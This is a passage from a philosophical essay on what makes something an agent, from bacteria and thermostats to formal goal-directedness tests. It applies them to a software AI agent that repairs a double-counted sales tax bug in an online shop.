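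The last case in the series is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which alternates between swimming straight and tumbling. Its flagella, long filaments that it rotates like corkscrews, form a bundle during a straight run, and some come loose during a tumble. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports that a run typically lasts 0.64 seconds and a tumble 0.19 seconds, with an average swimming speed of 40 micrometres per second. Runs last longer when they lead up a gradient, so the cells drift that way. *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms* reports a drift of 2.7 micrometres per second for the same strain. If those cells swam at a similar speed, their net progress up the gradient was about a fifteenth of the distance they swam.

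At that rate, a bacterium takes about six minutes to climb one millimetre, which the droplet in the maze covers in a second. But the bacterium is only about two micrometres long, so relative to their size the two make similar progress. How well something follows a gradient is therefore a poor guide to whether it is an agent. Unlike the droplets, the bacterium builds its own membrane and flagella from what it takes in, and it falls apart if it stops doing so.

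The table applies the three conditions to every test case except the two programs. Oil droplets have two rows because they differ so much from one another.

| Test case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | no | no | no |
| Acid on zinc | no | doubtful | no |
| Hurricane | yes | disputed | disputed |
| Thermostat | no | yes | no |
| Oil droplet that needs an outside gradient | no | no | no |
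| Oil droplet with its own fuel | disputed | yes | disputed |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes |
| Person | yes | yes | yes |

In the series from acid to bacterium, the droplet with its own fuel is the first to clearly meet the asymmetry condition. The process on its surface arguably meets the individuality and normativity conditions, but only the bacterium meets them without dispute.

### Flames and hurricanes

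The hurricane is a problem because it keeps itself going, and so does a candle flame. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air. Each of these processes depends on another and enables another, and none would last long alone, so the flame seems to meet the test for individuality. It also seems to change its interaction with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain it, since it would soon go out without the draught. Under a literal reading of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a candle flame is an agent.

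Some writers reply that flames and hurricanes lack goals. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine, hurricanes "just are", while living things try to find food and survive. This describes the intuition that flames and hurricanes differ from living things, but doesn't explain what the intuition is based on.

Soto and Sonnenschein reply more definitely that flames are "a-historical" because they can appear spontaneously wherever the conditions are right, whereas an organism comes only from another organism. This separates flames from organisms, but it seems to be the wrong kind of difference. If chemists built a bacterium from scratch, it would swim towards sugar like any other, and it would be strange to deny that it was an agent because it didn't come from another organism. Barandiaran and colleagues couldn't accept this reply either, because they take simple artificial cells to be clear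 examples of agency.

The best reply is that a flame doesn't regulate anything. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must compensate for whatever threatens it. When a flame weakens, so does its draught, and the flame draws in less air just when it may need more. A hurricane that moves over land loses the warm water that powers it and does nothing to get back to the sea. By contrast, a bacterium swimming away from food tumbles sooner and sets off in a new direction.

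This reply still admits some systems that its defenders might want to exclude. Egbert describes an experiment in which metal balls, four millimetres across and partly covered in oil, arrange themselves into branching chains under a high voltage. The chains need the voltage in order to last, and they reorient themselves to span places where it is high. Some simulated chemical patterns likewise move towards the chemical that sustains them. Egbert calls this a basic form of self-preservation. If a bacterium counts as an agent because it moves towards what keeps it going, it is hard to say why the chains don't.

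Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, reports that Moreno excludes self-propelled particles on the grounds that the individual particles can't have goals. But the conditions were supposed to determine whether such things can have goals. Moreno and Mossio could give the better answer that a cell has many constraints that maintain one another, while a chain of metal balls has very few. This difference is one of degree, so they would need to say how many constraints are enough.

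Babcock and McShea accept that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it. Their position is consistent, but anyone who began convinced that the weather doesn't do things for itself will probably conclude that their standard for agency is too low.

### Whose norm it is

Another objection is that the norm belongs to the observer. A bacterium dies if it runs out of sugar, and a candle goes out if it runs out of wax. Both are facts about cause and effect. If we call the bacterium's death a *failure*, we seem to be adding our own preference for its survival. James DiFrisco makes a related point in Quanta Magazine. He holds that natural selection has adapted organisms to achieve certain things, and that we can't test whether they devise their own goals unless they can report their mental states.

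Barandiaran and colleagues can answer part of this. An observer doesn't choose what a bacterium needs. Anyone can change a thermostat's standard by turning the dial, but nobody can make plain water nourishing to a bacterium by deciding that it is. That difference is enough to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat. But Barandiaran and colleagues also use the word "ought", and it doesn't follow from this difference that the bacterium *ought* to survive, even from its own point of view.

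The figures for *E. coli* raise a more specific difficulty, because the cells in the drift experiment were attracted to a chemical they can't metabolise, a relative of the amino acid aspartate. Egbert explains that bacteria follow gradients in two ways. In some cases, the cell responds to how well its metabolism is running. In others, receptors on its surface detect a particular chemical, whatever that chemical does for the cell. Researchers can tell these apart by studying mutants that can't metabolise an attractant. If the mutants still swim towards it, their metabolism isn't guiding them.

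Barandiaran and colleagues list only the metabolic kind as a clear case of agency. They leave open how to classify behaviour that is usually beneficial but comes from a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, as a reflex does. It seems right that cells swimming towards a useless chemical are making a mistake, and that only something with a norm can make one. But the obvious explanation of the mistake is that the receptors evolved because they led the cells' ancestors to useful chemicals, so the norm would come partly from evolution and not only from what the cell is doing to maintain itself. By contrast, the droplet with its own fuel moves according to how well its reaction is running, so in this respect it fits the definition better than *E. coli* does.

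Self-maintenance also gives the wrong standard for some animals. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. If the norm is for the salmon to keep itself going, it has failed, yet a biologist would say it succeeded. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that don't concern bodily survival, but they still derive those norms from something that maintains itself, and the salmon's offspring aren't part of the salmon.

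### Life or agency

Everything that clearly meets all three conditions is alive, so the conditions may define life rather than agency. This would not be a problem for Soto and Sonnenschein, who hold that only cells can have minimal agency. They exclude even viruses, which can do nothing without a host cell, and think it unlikely that machines could qualify.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't want to equate being alive with being an agent. They define a system as an agent for a particular interaction, so they can point out that living things take part in many interactions in which they aren't agents. The kitten is alive while its mother warms it, and so is the person with the tremor, but neither is the agent in these cases.

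This shows that agency isn't the same as life, but not that anything lifeless could have it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, but their examples of other self-maintaining networks, such as habits and patterns of brain activity, all occur in living things. The best lifeless candidates are the process on the surface of the oil droplet and perhaps the chains of metal balls, and few people would choose either as an example of an agent.

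People who use these conditions have to decide how much weight to give such cases. Excluding the droplets will probably mean requiring something like metabolism, and then asking whether a program is an agent will come close to asking whether it is alive. Admitting the droplets still excludes the rock, the acid and the thermostat, and leaves open what else might qualify.

Barandiaran and colleagues describe an ideal that their definition doesn't yet meet. Given a mathematical model of a system, but not what its variables stand for, we should be able to use the definition almost automatically to find the system's boundary, its norms and whether it was acting as an agent. At present, someone has to decide which quantities in the model count as conditions and which as variables, and a person who already thinks of the bacterium as an agent may well decide differently from one who doesn't.

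## Tests that compare an agent model with a simpler one

We can ask whether treating a system as an agent helps us predict what it will do, instead of listing conditions that an agent must meet. We don't have to decide whether the system is alive or maintains itself, so we can ask this about a program as easily as about a bacterium. Since 2018, AI researchers have turned the idea into several formal tests, and some have begun to apply similar measures to language models.

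### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's material. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This lets anyone who knows chess predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen, though few people could predict the move from the computer's circuits.

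*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, here the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, even when the network reacts to the board without searching ahead.

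A critic might say that this makes agency only a useful fiction. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. The strength of this reply depends on why the description is useful. Treating Shoham's light switch as a cooperative agent helps only observers who don't know how the switch works, so its usefulness is evidence about those observers. Treating AlphaGo as an agent helps even people who know how it works, which is better evidence about the system itself.

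### Why every system can have a goal

It is not enough that we *can* describe a system as pursuing a goal. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a system maximises it if no other behaviour would have earned a higher number. Take a falling rock and define its utility as follows:

U = 1 if the rock does exactly what it in fact does

U = 0 if it does anything else

The rock gets the highest possible score, 1, so it maximises its utility. The same construction works for acid, a hurricane, or a woman who trips on the stairs. We can't use it to predict anything, because we have to know what the rock does before we can write down its utility function.

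A utility function is also trivial if it gives every outcome the same value, such as 0. No behaviour can then do better than any other, so every system maximises the function perfectly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. It also suggests a sillier goal for the rock, which is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

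MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the made-to-measure utility function to overfitting, which is fitting a model so closely to past data that it doesn't generalise. One remedy is to penalise complicated goals, another is to allow only goals about something other than the system's own actions, and a third is to examine what the system would do in different circumstances. Each test below relies mainly on one of these remedies.

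### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a choice between two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a rule that gives an output for each history of inputs. An *agent* is a goal together with a rate of error, so it usually chooses one of the best actions for reaching its goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

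P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices. The averages can give some hypotheses more weight than others. The formula assumes that an agent and a device are equally likely before we see any behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. The devices could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to their own last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different fixed rules.

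When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" was enough to explain its path, without assuming that it wanted to avoid walls.

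Some of the other results depended on which hypotheses the researchers had included. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another balloon. It looked like a device when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but like an agent when they could change goals. The method gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device. Neither kind of explanation fitted that triangle well, but the method offers no third option.

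A more general version considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such rule is to work out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then do it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds only a fixed length to the description, which limits how strongly any evidence can favour the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so they propose a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show that the answer depends partly on how heavily the observer penalises each kind of explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

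### A target that moves eight times

A small example shows what data of this kind can and can't establish. Suppose someone moves a target eight times, alternating between a place on the left and a place on the right, and the system reaches it every time. The probability of this result depends on the model:

| Model | Probability of eight successes |
|---|---|
| Seeks the target, with a 5% chance of error each time | 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 |
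| Picks a side at random | 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 |
| Follows the rule "steer towards the light on the target", with a 5% chance of error each time | 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 |

The results favor the goal-seeker over the random mover by about 170 to 1, but they don't favor it over the one-rule device. More trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two models, because 100 successes would have a probability of about 0.006 under either one.

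The goal-seeker would have a slight advantage with the averages that Orseau and colleagues use in their experiments. If we don't know the error rate and treat every value as equally likely, the goal-seeker's probability of eight successes averages 1/9, or about 0.11. For a device with a separate unknown tendency for each side, the average is 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. The probability of an agent is then 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.04), about 74 per cent. The goal-seeker has this advantage only because one goal covers both sides, while this device needs a tendency for each. If we replace it with the one-rule device, whose rule also covers both sides, the probability goes back to 50 per cent.

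To tell the goal-seeker from the one-rule device, we have to change something, such as reversing the steering so that steering left moves the system right. Once the goal-seeker has detected the change, it will steer the other way and reach the target as often as before. The device will keep steering towards the light and end up on the wrong side. It could reach the target only by making an error, so its chance of eight successes would be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

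### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds its definition on this kind of change. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its *policy*, its way of choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. By contrast, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test might count this rock as an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that a single choice between two options already has such a short description that a goal can't shorten it.

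The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses three times in four and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times in four, the mouse would do better to choose left, and it would do so if it had learned this from repeated trials.

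Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the researchers stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available option and have a chance to learn about each change, assumptions that real mice and people don't reliably meet.

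#### The thermostat, with and without its designers

Suppose a thermostat is set to 19 degrees and the room is at 17. It switches on the heater, then switches it off when the room reaches 19. Now suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches on the cooler. The room drops to 16, which is still too cold, so the cooler stays on and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat does not adapt to the change in what its action does, so by this definition it is not an agent.

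The result changes if we count the designers as part of the system. If they had known that the thermostat would control a cooler, they would have made it turn the cooler on when the room was too warm. So the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

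That seems right, but including a person makes the test very easy to pass. If a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together count as an agent too. Comparing the results with and without each part is more informative. The ability to adapt belongs to the thermostat's designers, because they can still adapt without the thermostat, but it can't adapt without them.

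The bacterium does poorly on this test. The *E. coli* cells that swim towards a chemical they can't metabolise keep doing so although reaching it does them no good, so a single cell is like the thermostat with the cooler. Natural selection would probably change the behaviour over many generations, so the cell together with its evolutionary history might pass. But counting that history treats evolution as the bacterium's designer, and makes the bacterium look more like the thermostat than its self-maintenance suggested. A cell that steers by how well its metabolism is running has a better claim to agency, because it would stop following a chemical that no longer fed it.

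### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, proposed a graded score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. To calculate it, we choose a possible decision and a possible goal. For each possible level of success, we construct a model that behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving that level, so that we assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. We then find the model that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than a blind guess.

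For a single decision with n options, this comes to:

MEG = the highest average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability the model gave to the system's action. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives an average of −0.50, and a blind guess between left and right gives −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

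Scores add up over several decisions, so the system that reached the target eight times gets about 5.5, the maximum for eight choices between two places. The one-rule device also gets about 5.5. MEG compares the goal-directed model with random behaviour, not with a one-rule device. A high score is therefore evidence that a system's success wasn't luck, but it doesn't show whether the system was following a goal or a rule.

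The harder a goal is to achieve by accident, the more evidence success provides. In one experiment, a simulated system crossed a windy grid next to a cliff. The score for the best policy was 37.8 with the smallest goal, 16.8 with a goal three squares long, and 18.9 with the largest goal.

MEG doesn't automatically exclude the rock. Any system whose behaviour is completely fixed gets the maximum score if its goal can be about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goals about other things. Suppose we treat the rock as choosing between falling straight down and moving sideways, with the goal of reaching the ground. It always falls straight down and gets there, so it still scores 0.69. If we put a ledge beneath it in half the trials, so that it could reach the ground only by moving sideways, its score drops to 0 because, unlike an animal that wanted to get down, it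 doesn't go round the ledge.

The score therefore depends on the circumstances in which we observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest combining their measure with the kind of experimental changes that Kenton and colleagues use, but leave this for future work.

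### Applications to language models

These measures need care with language models. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it would not be very insightful to measure a model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, since the text is its action. For an agent repairing a program, it makes more sense to measure goal-directedness towards a result, such as a working program. The goal also has to include the user's instructions. Otherwise, an agent that creates a file on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday may look aimless even though its user asked for both.

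*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate having a goal from having the ability to reach it. It defines goal-directedness relative to what a model can do, so a model scores badly if it has the abilities a task requires but doesn't use them. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. This result is now old for such a fast-moving technology. Even if it still holds, it wouldn't count against agency, because a student who could solve every exam problem but stops trying halfway through is still an agent.

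Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into *functional agency*. A system has it if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat but credit a language model with some adaptation, because it adjusts its responses to the conversation so far. They describe the model's grasp of outcomes as correlations between prompts and responses, and place both this and its adaptation on the lowest level of their scales. The rating for outcomes is for the model alone and seems too low for a software AI agent, which can change a line of code, run the program and observe the result. Functional agency also requires a system to have autonomy in choosing its means, but not its goals.

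*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes up Dennett's question of when the intentional stance is worth adopting. It proposes a profile of five capacities, including how well a system uses its context and interaction history, and whether it revises its behaviour within a session. It requires good use of context and history for attributing beliefs to a system, and revision for attributing desires. A low profile suggests that the intentional stance will predict little. The profile is a practical way to avoid over-interpreting a simple chatbot, but it still needs checking against actual predictions.

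The adaptation test gives an uncertain result for language models because they normally stop learning after training. Kenton and colleagues say that the process of training a policy by trial and reward is an agent, but that the trained policy generally is not, because it can no longer adapt. But a software AI agent can change what it does without any change to its model. Suppose a fault makes the command for copying files delete them instead. The scheduled script would still run the command every night. A software AI agent that checked the folder would find the files missing and might try another command. We can call this a new policy, or part of a single fixed policy that always included trying something else when a copy failed.

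### How much depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of choice is unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four and claim that each depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables to include in a causal model, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity.

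The choice of variables can change whether Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent. The method requires the modeller to label some variables as *mechanisms*. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse looking for cheese on ice in two ways that they consider essentially the same causal model. The method finds an agent only in the version that labels mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is.

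*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. It therefore questions more generally whether an algorithm could sort agents from non-agents, even in principle.

Abel and colleagues call the commitments "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Whether two trains collide doesn't depend on the frame in which we measure their speeds. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around the running program, the software AI agent changes what it does when the copying command stops working, and the script doesn't. We could choose a frame in which neither counts as adapting, but that would ignore a difference that helps us predict which of them will lose the files. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive power. They offer a philosophical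 argument, not a formal proof, and leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

### Goal pursuit without origination

None of these tests detects where a change started. In the moving-target example, someone outside the system triggered all eight of its movements by moving the target. If the system had started each movement itself, its successes would have been just as probable and its MEG just as high.

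A low score also doesn't mean that a system started nothing. A radium atom decays without a trigger, and a baby may kick for no reason, but neither would score well, because no goal predicts what it does. Biehl treats whether a system starts change separately from whether it pursues a goal. He describes an agent as something that makes things happen and doesn't merely have things happen to it, and he formally defines action and perception but not what it is to pursue a goal.

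The tests detect something closer to guidance, like that of the driver who coasts downhill and would brake if the car went too fast. The adaptation test fits this best because it directly examines what a system would do if its actions stopped having their usual effects. Passing it shows that a software AI agent can guide a repair. To learn whether the repair originated with the program or with the user who asked for it, we would have to look at what caused the program to run.

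## Tracing what starts and sustains a software agent's activity

To see where a repair originates, we can follow one from start to finish. Suppose a fault in an online shop's program adds 20 per cent sales tax twice, so a £100 order comes to £144 instead of £120. The owner gives the job to a software AI agent and goes to lunch. A typical run might go like this:

1. The owner types "Customers are paying tax twice. Find out why and fix it."
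2. The harness adds some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
3. The model produces a request to search the program's files for the word "tax".
4. The harness runs the search and finds two lines that add tax, one for the shopping basket and one for the invoice.
5. The harness adds this result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
6. The model asks the harness to delete the basket line and run the program's tests. One test fails, because the website now shows prices without tax.
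7. The harness returns the failure. The model asks it to restore the basket line, delete the invoice line and run the tests again.
8. All the tests pass. The model produces a closing message that contains no request, and the harness stops.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that programs of this kind store their goals as text that people can read. Here the goal is the owner's sentence, which the program sends to the model again with every call.

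On the graded reading of "originate", the less the trigger determines about a change, the more the system originates it. The owner's sentence triggers the run but also limits where it can end, so she contributes more than the person who dropped the zinc into the acid. But the owner didn't know that two lines added tax, so she can't have chosen between them.

The harness is the link most like the middle billiard ball, since it carries text to the model and commands to the tools. The only thing it adds is another call to the model after each result. Without that call, the model would produce a single request and stop. So the harness keeps the activity going, although the model's output determines when it ends.

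The model does most of the selecting. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate in *Transforming Agency* that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needed about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise a short essay. Doing them by hand would take a person roughly 500 million years. The model's output matters here because it narrows the many edits that would fit the owner's sentence down to one. The amount of processing doesn't itself show that anything originates in the model, because even a mile-long row of dominoes only transmits a push.

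The tools mostly transmit, but the failed test adds something that came from neither the owner nor the model. The failure depended on both how the shop's program worked and the edit that the model had just requested. As with the swimming bacterium, the causes of the second edit include the system's own earlier action.

### Changing the model, then the instruction

We can separate the owner's contribution from the model's by imagining two swaps. If we keep the instruction and change the model, the new model might delete the invoice line straight away, combine the two lines into one, or fail to find the fault. The shop's program would end up different in its details, and perhaps still broken, but the run would still be about tax. If we instead keep the original model and have the owner ask for a Danish translation of her returns policy, the model would do nothing about the tax.

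So the instruction determines which task the program attempts, while the model determines how the program goes about it and whether it succeeds. The instruction and the model produce the repair jointly, and it would be a mistake to assign each a percentage of the credit. Similarly, changing either the length or the width of a rectangle changes its area, but no particular share of the area is due to the length.

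How much the model contributes also depends on the wording of the request. If the owner had written "Delete line 88 of the invoice file", almost any model would have made the same edit and done little more than transmit her decision. If she had written "Make the shop better", nearly everything about the result would have depended on the model. How closely the same product resembles the middle billiard ball can therefore vary widely from one run to the next.

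Soto and Sonnenschein would trace the model's contribution back to people, because they hold that a machine that appears to be an agent reflects the agency of the humans who created it. No model could repair a program without having learned from programs that people wrote. But the developers had never seen this shop's files, and none of them chose the invoice line. Shaping the model's abilities doesn't make them the source of its later choices, just as a teacher isn't the source of everything her pupils do.

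### The same change from a scheduled script

Suppose instead that a programmer finds the fault herself and writes a script to delete the invoice line at two o'clock in the morning, when the shop is quiet. The file ends up exactly the same, but the two programs would respond differently to changes in the situation:

| What we change | Software AI agent | Scheduled script |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trigger | attempts a different task | makes the same edit at a different time |
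| Only the model, or only the script | may make a different edit | makes a different edit |
| The faulty line is in another file | probably finds it | deletes the wrong line, or nothing |
| A test fails after the edit | probably tries another edit | leaves the shop broken |

On the graded reading, the script does better than the AI agent in the first row, because the script's trigger makes no difference to what it does. The same is true of a mousetrap.

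The last two rows show a difference that the graded reading misses. The programmer had worked out which line to delete before the script ran, so the script only carried out her decision at two o'clock. When the AI agent started, nobody had worked out what to edit. The edit was selected during the run, partly in response to a test result that no person had seen. In this sense the repair starts with the AI agent, even though the agent didn't start the run.

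The owner's sentence doesn't fix the edit in the way a sum fixes a pocket calculator's answer, which would be the same on any working calculator. So the calculator isn't a counterexample, even though it can also produce an answer that nobody has worked out.

It makes little difference whether a person or a timer starts the run. If the owner scheduled the AI agent to look for faults every night at two, her standing instruction would play the same part as a sentence she typed.

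### How long a program can work unattended

The length of time a program can work without help is not a reliable measure of its agency, because it is limited mainly by error. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a person talking to a chatbot can ignore its wrong answers, but mistakes accumulate when nobody is watching. They imagine a program that follows a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

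If each step has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing n steps is:

P(success) = 0.98ⁿ

The chance of completing every step correctly falls to about 50 per cent after 34 steps and 13 per cent after 100. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, a program would need to get each one right 99.93 per cent of the time. If the program noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, the share of steps left wrong would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and it would have an even chance of completing about 350 steps. The shop's AI agent benefited from this kind of checking when the failed test showed that its first edit was wrong.

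The 98 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any product. Measured times can also be ambiguous. If a program takes ten minutes to finish a repair that would take a programmer a day, we could say that it worked unattended for ten minutes or that it did a day's work. Neither description addresses whether the program originated the work. A thermostat can run unattended for ten years, and so can a script that copies files every night. A long unattended run is evidence of agency only if the program had to keep choosing what to do next, and even then it is evidence of guidance, not of where the run began.

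### Which part would be the agent

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions from the 2009 definition, which Barandiaran helped to write. They conclude that a language model fails individuality and normativity, and partly fails interactional asymmetry. They also find it hard to say whether the system is the input, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

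The weights are an unlikely source of the agent's activity. They are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone uses it, and thousands of runs can use the same weights at once without changing them. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) similarly restricts his claims about artificial agents to particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves.

A single running copy of the model at least does something, but it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. When the test fails, the model's only record that it requested the faulty edit is in the text. A copy on another computer could take over between two steps without affecting the repair.

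The combination of the model, the harness and the accumulated text is a better candidate, because it lasts for the whole run and can respond to its own mistakes. If we erased the text halfway through, the same model would have to start the investigation again, whereas a different but equally capable model could continue the repair if it had the text. Much of the activity's continuity therefore comes from the text. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes agency as a profile that includes goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning, acting for reasons and having a direct impact on the world. The harness increases the model's direct impact by connecting it to tools, even if the model itself stays the same.

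A group of copies could also be the agent. One copy might write repairs, another check them and a third choose between them. If the group regularly corrected its members' mistakes, we might predict its behaviour better by treating it as one agent, as we sometimes do with a committee.

Writing about chatbots in 2023, Van Lier argues in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself, because the user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. She therefore attributes the text to a "collaborative agent" made up of a person and a machine, with the person supervising, an idea she takes from Nyholm. This describes someone drafting a letter with a chatbot very well. It is less convincing for a shop owner who is at lunch while the agent works, although she did set the task and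 somebody probably wrote the tests.

For a single repair, the model with its harness and text seems the most sensible choice. But none of these combinations meets the individuality condition. Engineers decided which programs to connect, and no part of the system produces the others or keeps them from decaying.

Whether the AI agent meets the asymmetry condition is harder to decide. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model's response to a prompt to something rolling downhill along a fixed, though probabilistic, path. They accept that feeding outputs back, especially with memory and tools, lets a model partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape". The AI agent does this when it edits a file and then responds to the result. It might also add a line to the shop's program that prints each price, so that it learns more from the next test. That would change the conditions under which it and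 the program interact, as the asymmetry condition requires. If a thermostat meets this condition by switching on a heater, the AI agent seems to meet it too.

Barandiaran and Almendros would still deny that the shop's AI agent is an autonomous agent, because it lacks individuality and norms of its own. They distinguish an *operation*, which someone else defines, from an *action*, which the agent defines, and say that machines perform only operations. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". The library comparison fits a chatbot better than the shop's agent, which, unlike a library, makes changes on a user's behalf.

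### What follows from human upkeep

People supply the AI agent's electricity, build its computers and replace the parts that fail. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that this reflects a fundamental difference between programs and organisms. A living cell manufactures itself. The molecules that read its DNA are themselves produced by that reading, and they take their working shape only in the environment that the whole cell maintains. Engineers instead keep a computer's software as separate as possible from its hardware, so that one machine can run many programs. Repairing the shop's program doesn't make or mend any part of the computer.

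Jaeger concludes that programs have no agency of their own and act only on behalf of people. He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm" and rename the field "algorithmic mimicry". He grants that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but argues that such simulations must be incomplete. He also thinks that making a model larger wouldn't give it agency, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

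Organisms depend on outside help as well. Bacteria need sugar, plants need light, and babies need others to provide almost everything. Jaeger already accepts this for energy, since he says an organism can maintain itself only by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. He distinguishes organisms from computers by what they do with the energy. A bacterium uses it to build the structures that keep it alive, whereas a computer turns electricity into calculations and heat.

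The reply works better when applied to care. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse looking after a man in hospital. Like the kitten that its mother warms, he isn't the agent of the care he receives. But if he asks for a glass of water, that is his action, however much he depends on the nurse. So something can be an agent even if others keep it going. Jaeger can still point out that the man's body keeps making new blood cells, while the computer does nothing similar.

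A tapeworm depends completely on its host for food but builds its own body from that food. A program in a data centre is more like the viruses that Soto and Sonnenschein exclude, because it supplies instructions and relies on machinery it did not make.

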